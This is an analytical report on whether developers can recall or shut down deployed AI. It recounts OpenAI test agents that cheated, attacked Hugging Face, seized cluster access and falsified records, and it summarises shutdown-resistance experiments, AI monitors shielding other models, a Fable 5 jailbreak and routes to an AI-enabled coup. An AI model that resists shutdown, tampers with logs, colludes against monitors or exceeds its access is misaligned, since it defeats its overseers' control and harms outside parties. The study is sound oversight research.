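To measure how well several models could break into software, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in environments that it had meant to seal off from the internet and from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face. The agents mainly wanted clues about how OpenAI would score the test. They had read a published paper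 about the test and planned around a check that OpenAI was not using.

To stop these agents, OpenAI had to take the same steps as in a recall: notice the fault, decide to act and reach all the copies. The technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give the dates. Stopping the agents was not a recall in the usual sense, because about 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

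| Date in 2026 | What people or systems at OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
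| July 4–7 | Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage, and staff found an unauthorized administrator account | Staff closed the known gaps, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing |
| July 19–20 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13, when Hugging Face shut them out. About a week later, OpenAI decided to stop the tests. This was too late to prevent any of that harm, but it interrupted agents that had since gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

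People or software at OpenAI had noticed something wrong three times before the attack, so detection was only part of the problem. According to OpenAI, the responders knew on June 27 that agents were using the service as a message board. Only a small number of employees used the research model, so stopping the test would have been far less disruptive than recalling a public product, but the staff on call saw no need to stop it. In the formula's terms, *a* was lower than one would have guessed for a stop that would have caused so little disruption.

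The repairs in early July removed one way for the agents to misbehave but not their tendency to do so. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the agents' message board, but METR found that agents were communicating again by a different method within a day of the tests restarting. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could already reach the earlier board.

OpenAI argues that it could have caught the agents. It already had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, and METR's agreement with the company excluded any judgment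 of OpenAI's safeguards.

Monitoring of this kind depends on accurate records, and the agents were experimenting with falsifying theirs. According to METR, at least a fifth of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. The falsifications METR found were obvious experiments meant to fool an automated scorer, with no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. If the agents had got better at it, they would still have misled a developer that relies on the same records to detect faults.

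### Reaching all the copies

The incident gives the shared-fault argument some support. METR counted 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, although the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model. But they were also reading each other's messages, so persuasion may explain some of what looks like a shared fault. OpenAI found that a few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical.

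The copies could be stopped. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. METR does not know the cause but thinks an outside process probably killed the agents. If so, the most capable agents in the group had no defense against an unexpected shutdown.

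Even inside one company, though, it took time to reach every copy. OpenAI began stopping tests around July 20, and by July 23 staff reported having shut down the whole family of research models and locked the weights. On July 29 they found one more version still running. A developer recalling a public model would have to search more widely, including at cloud partners.

Stopping a model also does not remove what it has already made or taken. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found secret keys and computer code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. The second model had been trained differently after the initial stage. If OpenAI had replaced the first model with the second a week earlier, some of the harm would have continued, so zero is too optimistic a value for s.

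### Would a model resist shutdown?

Soares and colleagues expected resistance because shutdown gets in the way of a system's goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this shows only that survival helps with some particular goal. A system may have many goals, and respect for people's wishes could be one of them. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked. A system could likewise prefer to keep working and still prefer to stop if someone tells it to. Experiments are beginning to test whether developers can reliably train such a preference.

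Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran the best-known experiment in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of math problems, and the models had to run a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, the models received a message saying that the next use of the command would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95% of the time.

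Critics object that the instructions were ambiguous. Palisade had told the models to complete the problems, so a model that got past the shutdown script may have been trying to obey. Palisade tested this by adding an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when it was told that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and to 2% when it was told that the instruction outranked all others.

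Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, found that resistance disappeared when they explained to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep running the command. It also disappeared when they told the models that the purpose was to wipe them and install a more capable system. A model that cared about its survival should have resisted that most of all, so this result counts heavily against reading the original rates as self-preservation. Palisade replied, as quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, that models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world, which is a fair point about safety even if it concedes the point about motives.

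*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the ambiguity differently. The researchers took recordings of agents working on programming jobs, inserted a stop request partway through, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could use a tool to check whether the request came from the operator it had been told to trust. The researchers tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, 63,000 tests in all.

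| Model | Failed to stop, with a way to check the request | Failed to stop, with no way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

These rates come from Terminal-Bench 2, the task set where the models failed to stop most often. Across all seven models, the rate of failing to stop with the checking tool was 3.6% there, 0.8% on a second set of tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. The gap between the columns suggests that much of the apparent resistance is doubt about who is asking, and that the ambiguity objection was largely right.

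In the sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the request does not explain them all. Kimi K3, for example, checked a request, learned that it was valid, and still asked for a delay because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. Kimi also took a warning that its budget was nearly gone as a reason to hurry, even though the warning came with an order to stop. The model need not fear being switched off to behave this way, but a developer trying to stop a harmful task would have the same problem either way.

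A model can also be too ready to stop. Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown orders in files that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 orders. Qwen obeyed none, but it was also the model most likely to ignore genuine orders. Unless a model can verify orders, training it to stop more readily would also make it easier for strangers to shut down.

The gap between Palisade's 88 to 95% and the newer figures does not show that models have become much safer, because the tasks and models were different, and Biyani and colleagues recorded what a model proposed to do next without carrying out its commands on the benchmark tasks. Both experiments also depend on the model's cooperation, which a developer that hosts the model does not need. The developer can stop passing requests to the model, as OpenAI's Control Room does for research jobs, and the model then produces nothing,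 whether or not it would have resisted. Resistance becomes a serious obstacle to recall when an agent can interfere with the systems that would stop it. The agents that gained control of a research cluster in July came closer to that than any model in a shutdown experiment.

A system could also evade recall by copying itself to computers that the developer does not control. The developer could still shut down its own servers, but r would fall below 1, as it does for open weights. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence that AI systems can do this as "speculative", because the only two studies in their review conflict. They rate self-preservation "weakly plausible". They also warn that researchers may never get strong evidence, since responsible ones will not release a dangerous system to see whether it spreads. For now, developers have better reason to worry about late detection than about escape,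 though the July incident shows that agents can already access outside computers without permission.

### When the people deciding depend on the AI

People have to decide to recall a model, and the model may affect their decision, even without any plan to do so. For example, customers' attachment to GPT-4o led OpenAI to restore it. A model that flatters people gains defenders, who will object to its recall whether or not it is dangerous.

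There is also some evidence of AI systems deliberately pressuring people. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that proposed a change to a widely used piece of software. After the volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. That dispute was minor, but staff deciding whether to withdraw a model could face the same tactic, or blackmail, which some models have tried in fictional tests.

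The more ordinary danger is that people will rely on AI to judge whether an AI is at fault. METR had more than a thousand very long records to examine in six days, so it had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had run about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that these AI readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the action was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific sign that the AI readers had lied, but said it could not rule this out.

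The problem will be worse if AI monitors favor other AI systems. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would result in another model's shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that all seven acted to protect the other model, with tactics that included deceiving the user and disabling the shutdown. These were staged tests, and a model that protects a fictional model in a test may not protect a real one in deployment. But developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI, because no human staff could read everything, and this is where such a tendency would do the most damage. A developer can reduce the risk by using a monitor from a different family of models and by having people check a sample of its reports.

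### The cost of stopping a model that people need

A developer should stop a model when p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that an alarm is genuine, H is the harm that stopping would then prevent, and C is the harm that stopping would cause. C is many times higher for a model that hospitals, banks and power companies have built into their work than for a new product. If C rises tenfold and H stays the same, the probability needed to justify stopping also rises tenfold. Hidden faults produce weak evidence, so developers are least likely to be sure enough to stop a model when stopping it would cause the most harm.

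Sparing trusted users from a recall is harder when the danger is misalignment rather than misuse. An allowlist can spare trusted hospitals if the danger comes from other users, but a misaligned model has the same fault at the hospital as everywhere else. The developer can then exempt the hospital only if the fault doesn't matter for its work, or if an older model without the fault is ready to take over. Keeping such a fallback running costs money even when nothing goes wrong, but it lowers C more reliably than anything else a developer could do.

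OpenAI's experience shows that expense and delay affect less disruptive decisions too. After the July incident, it paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which OpenAI says came at significant cost and delayed its research. It did so after an attack on another company had made the danger obvious, whereas in June, with weaker evidence, it had been unwilling to interrupt a single test. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts now makes stopping the default while the evidence is still unclear. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, the same rule would cause many needless interruptions, and few companies would adopt it.

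### Open weights

No one can stop every copy of an open-weight model, although anyone running a copy can stop their own. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic opposed a ban on open weights but gave both misuse and alignment problems as reasons for concern about models that their developers can't withdraw. Anthropic sells hosted models, but open-weight developers also accept that released weights can't be withdrawn.

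Misuse and misalignment still differ in how users respond to a warning about a model they have downloaded. A hospital that learns its model falsifies records has a strong reason to act because the hospital itself is harmed, whereas someone who downloaded the same model to commit fraud will ignore the warning. The open-weight case in the table therefore has an r of 0.3, while a similar case of misuse would have an r close to zero. The 0.3 could be much higher if most copies ran on a few large cloud services that take warnings seriously.

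It could also be lower. Casper and colleagues point out that developers and researchers have trouble tracking where open-weight models spread and how people use them, and that different groups often modify the same model in turn. Someone operating a model that has been modified three times may not know which warning applies to it. Further training may have removed the fault from some versions and worsened it in others, so each operator would have to test its own copy before deciding whether to stop running it.

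## What happened when a leading model was withdrawn from everyone?

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide. The US government had ordered the company to stop serving foreign nationals, and Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. This is the clearest test so far of global shutdown. Microsoft pulled Tay and Meta pulled Galactica after the models embarrassed them, but Fable 5 worked well and Anthropic wanted to keep selling it.

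### Four days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, which lets organizations use the model to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that block cybersecurity requests. Fable was therefore safer than Mythos almost entirely because of safeguards that somebody might get around.

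Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9, after US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had examined Fable. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a prompt that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos.

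On Friday, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline, while its older models kept running.

Lutnick had imposed an export control, a rule that makes a company get a government license before it sends sensitive technology abroad. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes his letter, which required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the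 country can count as exporting it, so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

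Two weeks of talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US institutions on June 26. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on July 1.

### Two accounts of one afternoon

The government and Anthropic agree on the dates but on little else about June 12. Many of the people who described the calls spoke anonymously, and all had a side to defend. The main named source on the government's side is David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, whose version appears in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's version from the evening of June 12.

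| Question | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | Serious. Officials had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had proof. | Minor. It revealed simple flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. |
| Could Anthropic have avoided the order? | Yes. Officials spent hours asking it to fix or withdraw Fable, and it refused. | No. Officials announced a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. |
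| Did Chinese access matter? | Partly, according to one person familiar with the decision, who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos. | Officials did not mention it in these talks. |

The accounts of the calls differ less than they seem to. Politico's government sources said Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Officials could have taken that as a refusal even if Anthropic remembered it as a reasonable request. A person close to the company said Amodei was on the phone by about 1:15 p.m., so the two sides had roughly four hours to settle a technical disagreement before the letter arrived.

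### Fast to stop, slow to restart

Anthropic took less than five hours to carry out the order. The withdrawal applied to every customer, including those who used the models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly and completely.

This episode is much weaker evidence that developers will withdraw a model when they should. Anthropic believed the jailbreak was minor and did not want to withdraw Fable, but an outside order required it to. In the formula for the harm that a recall averts, the order raised *a*, the chance that the developer acts in time, from a low value to nearly 1. Fable had also been public for only three days, and customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would have been a harder test.

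Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, partly because it had no way to exclude only foreigners, as the government wanted. Mythos 5 was more dangerous than Fable but came back first, because the government could approve its users by name and Fable had too many users for anyone to do that.

If other models could do what the jailbroken Fable did, attackers lost almost nothing. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, notes that two Chinese companies released capable models with open weights around the time of the ban, though he does not claim that they matched Mythos. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that people are "only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

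### A stricter filter

Anthropic fixed the fault by training a new classifier to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for these extra refusals, so outsiders can't weigh them against the 99% block rate.

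Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic said Amazon's technique got only this far. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one harmful ability, and the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, would unlock a whole class of them. Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

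To support its view, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic listed, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, models the government had not acted against could produce the output that alarmed officials.

Anthropic is a party to the dispute, however. It chose the models, ran the tests and had a great deal of money at stake. The tests also cover only what Amazon's researchers reported, not what a skilled attacker might have got from Fable after a month with the same trick.

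Some outsiders reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, read Amazon's report and found that the technique was essentially the words "fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). She thought that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Anthropic had asked for her review, so it is less independent than it first appears. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, Commerce's own experts thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

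Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily someone can find them. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are sound, but it might score high on ease of discovery, since three ordinary words were enough. The two sides may have been judging the same jailbreak by different criteria.

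### How the government used Anthropic's switch

The US government could withdraw the models without access to Anthropic's servers because it had legal power over the company, and the company had kept the ability to shut its models off. A developer may intend to use that ability only for safety, but it can't promise that the government it answers to will do the same.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it must get a license and takes effect without public consultation. The Commerce Department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not required it.

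Lawyers doubted that export-control law covered the order, since Fable's users access it remotely and never receive its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

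Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because someone with access can ask it huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers (distillation). The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person could work backward from it to the source code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government and thought there was at least a plausible legal framework, though no standards for using it.

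These doubts did not slow the shutdown. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. A company facing criminal penalties will usually comply before it argues, so a government with a weak legal case can still get a model withdrawn for weeks.

During those weeks, the government influenced all four powers, although it used formal authority only over who could have access. It decided which customers could have Mythos 5 back, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic tightened Fable's filter while working with officials. It also agreed to report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s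 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

The government does not always need an order to restrict access to a model. Weeks before Fable's release, officials asked Anthropic to cut off a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic did so. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's voluntary review process. The shutdown gives developers a reason to treat government requests as orders.

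### Reasons without evidence

Lutnick's June 12 letter did not explain why the controls were necessary. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, when Lutnick lifted the controls he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, but he did not describe that evaluation.

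The jailbreak can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos went to selected partners who were supposed to have its cybersecurity abilities, so a way around Fable's safeguards was no reason to take it from them. Suspicion about who those partners were explains the order better. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. If suspicion about the partners was the main reason for the order, the government's serious concern was about Mythos, even though it presented the order as a response to a problem with Fable.

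The order may also have been a punishment. The Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. An official complained to Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the administration regretted giving Anthropic another chance. This does not prove that the order was meant to punish Anthropic, but the government had given outsiders little evidence to rule that out.

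Officials had good reasons to keep some things secret. Publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers, and information about Chinese access may come from spies. But these reasons don't justify withholding the standard the government applied, the name of the body that did the assessment, or the conditions for lifting the order. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about all three in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting. By July some members wanted a legal process for emergency shutdowns, and two of them introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported.

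### Was the order justified?

The case for the government starts with Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Fable was Mythos with safeguards. When a trusted partner showed that someone could get around a safeguard, officials did not know the extent of the flaw. Waiting a week to find out could have given attackers a week with the model. The withdrawal was reversible, and few customers depended on a model that was three days old. In the rule that a developer should stop a model when p × H exceeds C, H might have been enormous and C was as low as it would ever be. Mayer Brown, despite its legal doubts, accepted that the public record gave the security concern a factual basis. Krikorian, a harsh critic of the order, was also inclined to believe the officials who had been briefed on the threat.

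A Commerce spokesman defended the order by pointing to how quickly the government had dealt with its concerns. Anthropic produced a better filter within three weeks. But that speed also supports the critics' case, because Anthropic could have kept Fable running with a crude block on the technique for a few days and then refined it. Officials say they asked for a fix and that Anthropic dismissed the problem. If so, the company deserves some of the blame for what followed.

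Security professionals argued that C was much higher than officials thought, because defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Krikorian gives the example of Firefox, whose engineers had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with an earlier version of Mythos. Defenders lost this help at once because they obey the law. Some of them were customers, which gave them an interest in the outcome but also showed them what they had lost. Moussouris complained in July that the restored Fable's safeguards still got in defenders' way.

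A brief pause of Fable was defensible given what officials could have known that Friday. It is harder to defend banning both models indefinitely without giving Anthropic a written account of the fault or saying how the ban could end. Unpublished intelligence could make the ban on Mythos easier to defend, but it would not excuse the failure to set conditions for lifting it.

### What customers and allies learned

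The withdrawal forced many companies to switch to another model on a Friday night. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to search for every tool that might send requests to the withdrawn models, including software set to adopt the newest version automatically. The firm also warned that a replacement might need new checks against internal policies, promises to customers and industry rules. Companies that had kept an older model as their default had far less to do.

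Foreign governments had a bigger problem, because the order targeted their citizens and they had no say in it. Park (2026) reported in *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* that South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing. They lost a tool for protecting their networks because of a dispute in Washington. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on American decisions. The order also clashed with a US program to sell American AI to friendly countries. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes that program as a key part of the president's AI policy.

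Before the controls ended, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicted that such countries might turn to Chinese models instead. A frustrated ally may well keep buying the best model available, but the way access returned gave allies reason to worry. American institutions got Mythos 5 back first, and when Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still coordinating with the US government over access for its international partners.

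## Could control over deployed AI help a small group take or keep power?

Some critics of developer control fear that someone who commands enough advanced AI might be able to seize a country, or keep control of one after losing the public's support. This would be a far more ambitious use of developer control than the US government's order of June 2026.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the best-known version of this argument. It considers AI that outdoes the best human experts at work such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 comes close to that level at breaking into computers, but no government has yet replaced its army or civil service with AI, so the argument is mostly about future AI.

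### Ruling without consent

A ruler who wants to arrest opponents needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to do it, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the victims. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of Alpha, an elite security unit, would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

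The argument that AI could remove this protection goes as follows:

1. People who want to take or keep power need many others to work for them, and those others can withhold their work.
2. AI systems can do a growing share of that work, from reading intercepted messages to, eventually, commanding armed drones.
3. An AI system obeys whoever controls it, unless that person has allowed it to refuse.
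4. So someone who controls enough AI can manage with far fewer willing people.

The same reasoning applies to staying in power. Rulers have usually depended on their subjects to grow food, run factories and pay taxes, which is why a general strike can bring a government down. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, a strike would hurt the ruler much less.

The second step is a forecast, but it only has to come true in part, because plotters need to replace only the people who would refuse, such as the unit outside the parliament building. The third step is weaker than it looks, because people who order AI to take over a government can't be sure whom it will serve afterward. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company although nobody had asked them to. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a reader similarly argued that plotters would have to trust AI with the takeover and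 could not easily use people to keep it in check, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. That risk should deter sensible plotters, but reckless ones would go ahead and expose everyone to both a coup and an AI takeover.

### Three routes to a takeover

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers or officials with AI that is openly loyal to them personally. Somebody could give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until that person needs it. The system might pass this loyalty on to its successors, since AI increasingly helps to build them. Or a few people could have access to AI abilities that nobody else can match, for example because a company keeps its best model for internal use and runs thousands of copies to plan and hack.

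| Route | How someone could do it through development alone | How someone could do it with powers over a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Train the model to obey that leader before anyone deploys it | Patch a model in service, or drop its content filters for one customer |
| Secret loyalty | Plant it in training, before release | Hide it in a patch |
| Exclusive access | Never release the strongest model | Use cutoffs or a global shutdown against the public while insiders stay connected, or filter everyone's answers except theirs |

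All three routes are possible without any of the four powers. A person in charge of development can choose a model's loyalties before release or keep the model private, and a leader who holds the weights can retrain it. Taking the four powers away from developers would therefore leave much of the danger in place. The powers add a way to change systems that a country already depends on. A police force could test a model, find that it follows the law, and a year later receive a patch that makes it loyal to someone else. An insider could make such a change without the company's leaders knowing.

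The Pentagon's right to approve updates to Claude guards against Anthropic using them to take or keep power. But it would not stop a defense secretary who wanted an army of personally loyal AI, and Anthropic says it could neither see this happening nor cut off the department's access. A customer that no longer depends on the developer can use the model for good or bad purposes.

In late June, officials chose by name which US institutions could regain access to Mythos 5, a mild precedent for exclusive access to a deployed model. There were ordinary security reasons to restrict a powerful hacking tool, and nobody was trying to seize power. But a government with worse intentions could use the same kind of list to arm its supporters and leave everyone else defenseless.

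### Building, supplying and controlling AI

In *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, Matthew Barnett (2024) separates three things people can mean when they warn that AI is becoming concentrated. Development is concentrated if a few organizations build most of the leading models. Supply is concentrated if a few companies run models for everyone else. Control is concentrated if a few people decide what AI systems do, and in the extreme case all the systems obey a single president.

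Barnett argued that the concentration of AI development, supply and control can vary separately. A lone developer could license its model to hundreds of hosting companies, or two or three hosts could serve the whole world while letting customers set their own tasks and train their own variants. Barnett judged in 2024 that development and supply were becoming concentrated, but that control was still widely spread because so many people directed AI for their own ends.

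One reader objected that the three form a chain, in which a developer or host can cut off everyone who depends on it. The reader expected this to happen once AI became powerful enough. Barnett replied by comparing AI with rented computers. Amazon owns the servers its cloud customers use and has the final say over them in a conflict, but it needs those customers' money, so in practice it lets them run more or less what they like. Contracts and laws could strengthen users' position further, as they do for people with bank accounts. Barnett granted that people might one day discover that a host, or a government able to nationalize it, had been in control all along.

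The threat of losing customers restrains suppliers in ordinary business, as OpenAI's quick restoration of GPT-4o showed. But it works only if customers notice an abuse, have a comparable product to move to, and can leave before the abuse harms them. It gave Fable's users no leverage in June 2026, because the order came from the government and Anthropic already wanted to keep them as customers. The threat also depends on the company still caring about revenue, so it may discourage a supplier from minor exploitation of its customers but would do little to deter people who expect to rule a country.

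Barnett's third category also combines two kinds of control. Users direct a hosted model from day to day, but the host can overrule all of them with a patch, a filter, a cutoff or a shutdown. Control looks widely spread as long as the host doesn't intervene. The argument about coups concerns what happens if it does, and counting current AI users can't settle that.

### Whom should a correctable AI obey?

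Safety researchers want AI to be corrigible because its developer may have trained it badly. But the more readily a model accepts correction, the better it would serve someone who corrects it for a bad purpose. Alpha's members could refuse an order in 1991, and their commanders had no way to retrain them quickly.

The question of who corrects a deployed AI also arises in cases far milder than a coup. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recalls that researchers criticized Anthropic for altering a model's behavior without informing users. Anthropic reversed course, but Konwinski still objected that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make, and wrote that "good intentions are not a governance system". Announcing every patch and filter could answer the researchers' complaint but not Konwinski's, because the developer would still be deciding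 alone.

One possible safeguard is an AI that refuses certain orders no matter who gives them. In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. But the company also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown. So if Claude refused to plan a coup for Anthropic's leaders, they could retrain it until it agreed. The refusal would still slow them down and force them to involve the staff who run the training, some of whom might object or call a journalist.

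Anthropic could try to close this gap by training Claude to resist retraining whenever it suspects a plot. But then a model that was misaligned, or wrong about its developer's motives, would have a reason to resist the correction it needed. The model would also have to tell legitimate correction from illegitimate, often by relying on what people tell it, and plotters would lie. Anthropic has instead given its official decision-making processes the last word on safety, so how well this arrangement guards against a plot depends on who controls those processes.

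### Who gives the orders at Anthropic and OpenAI

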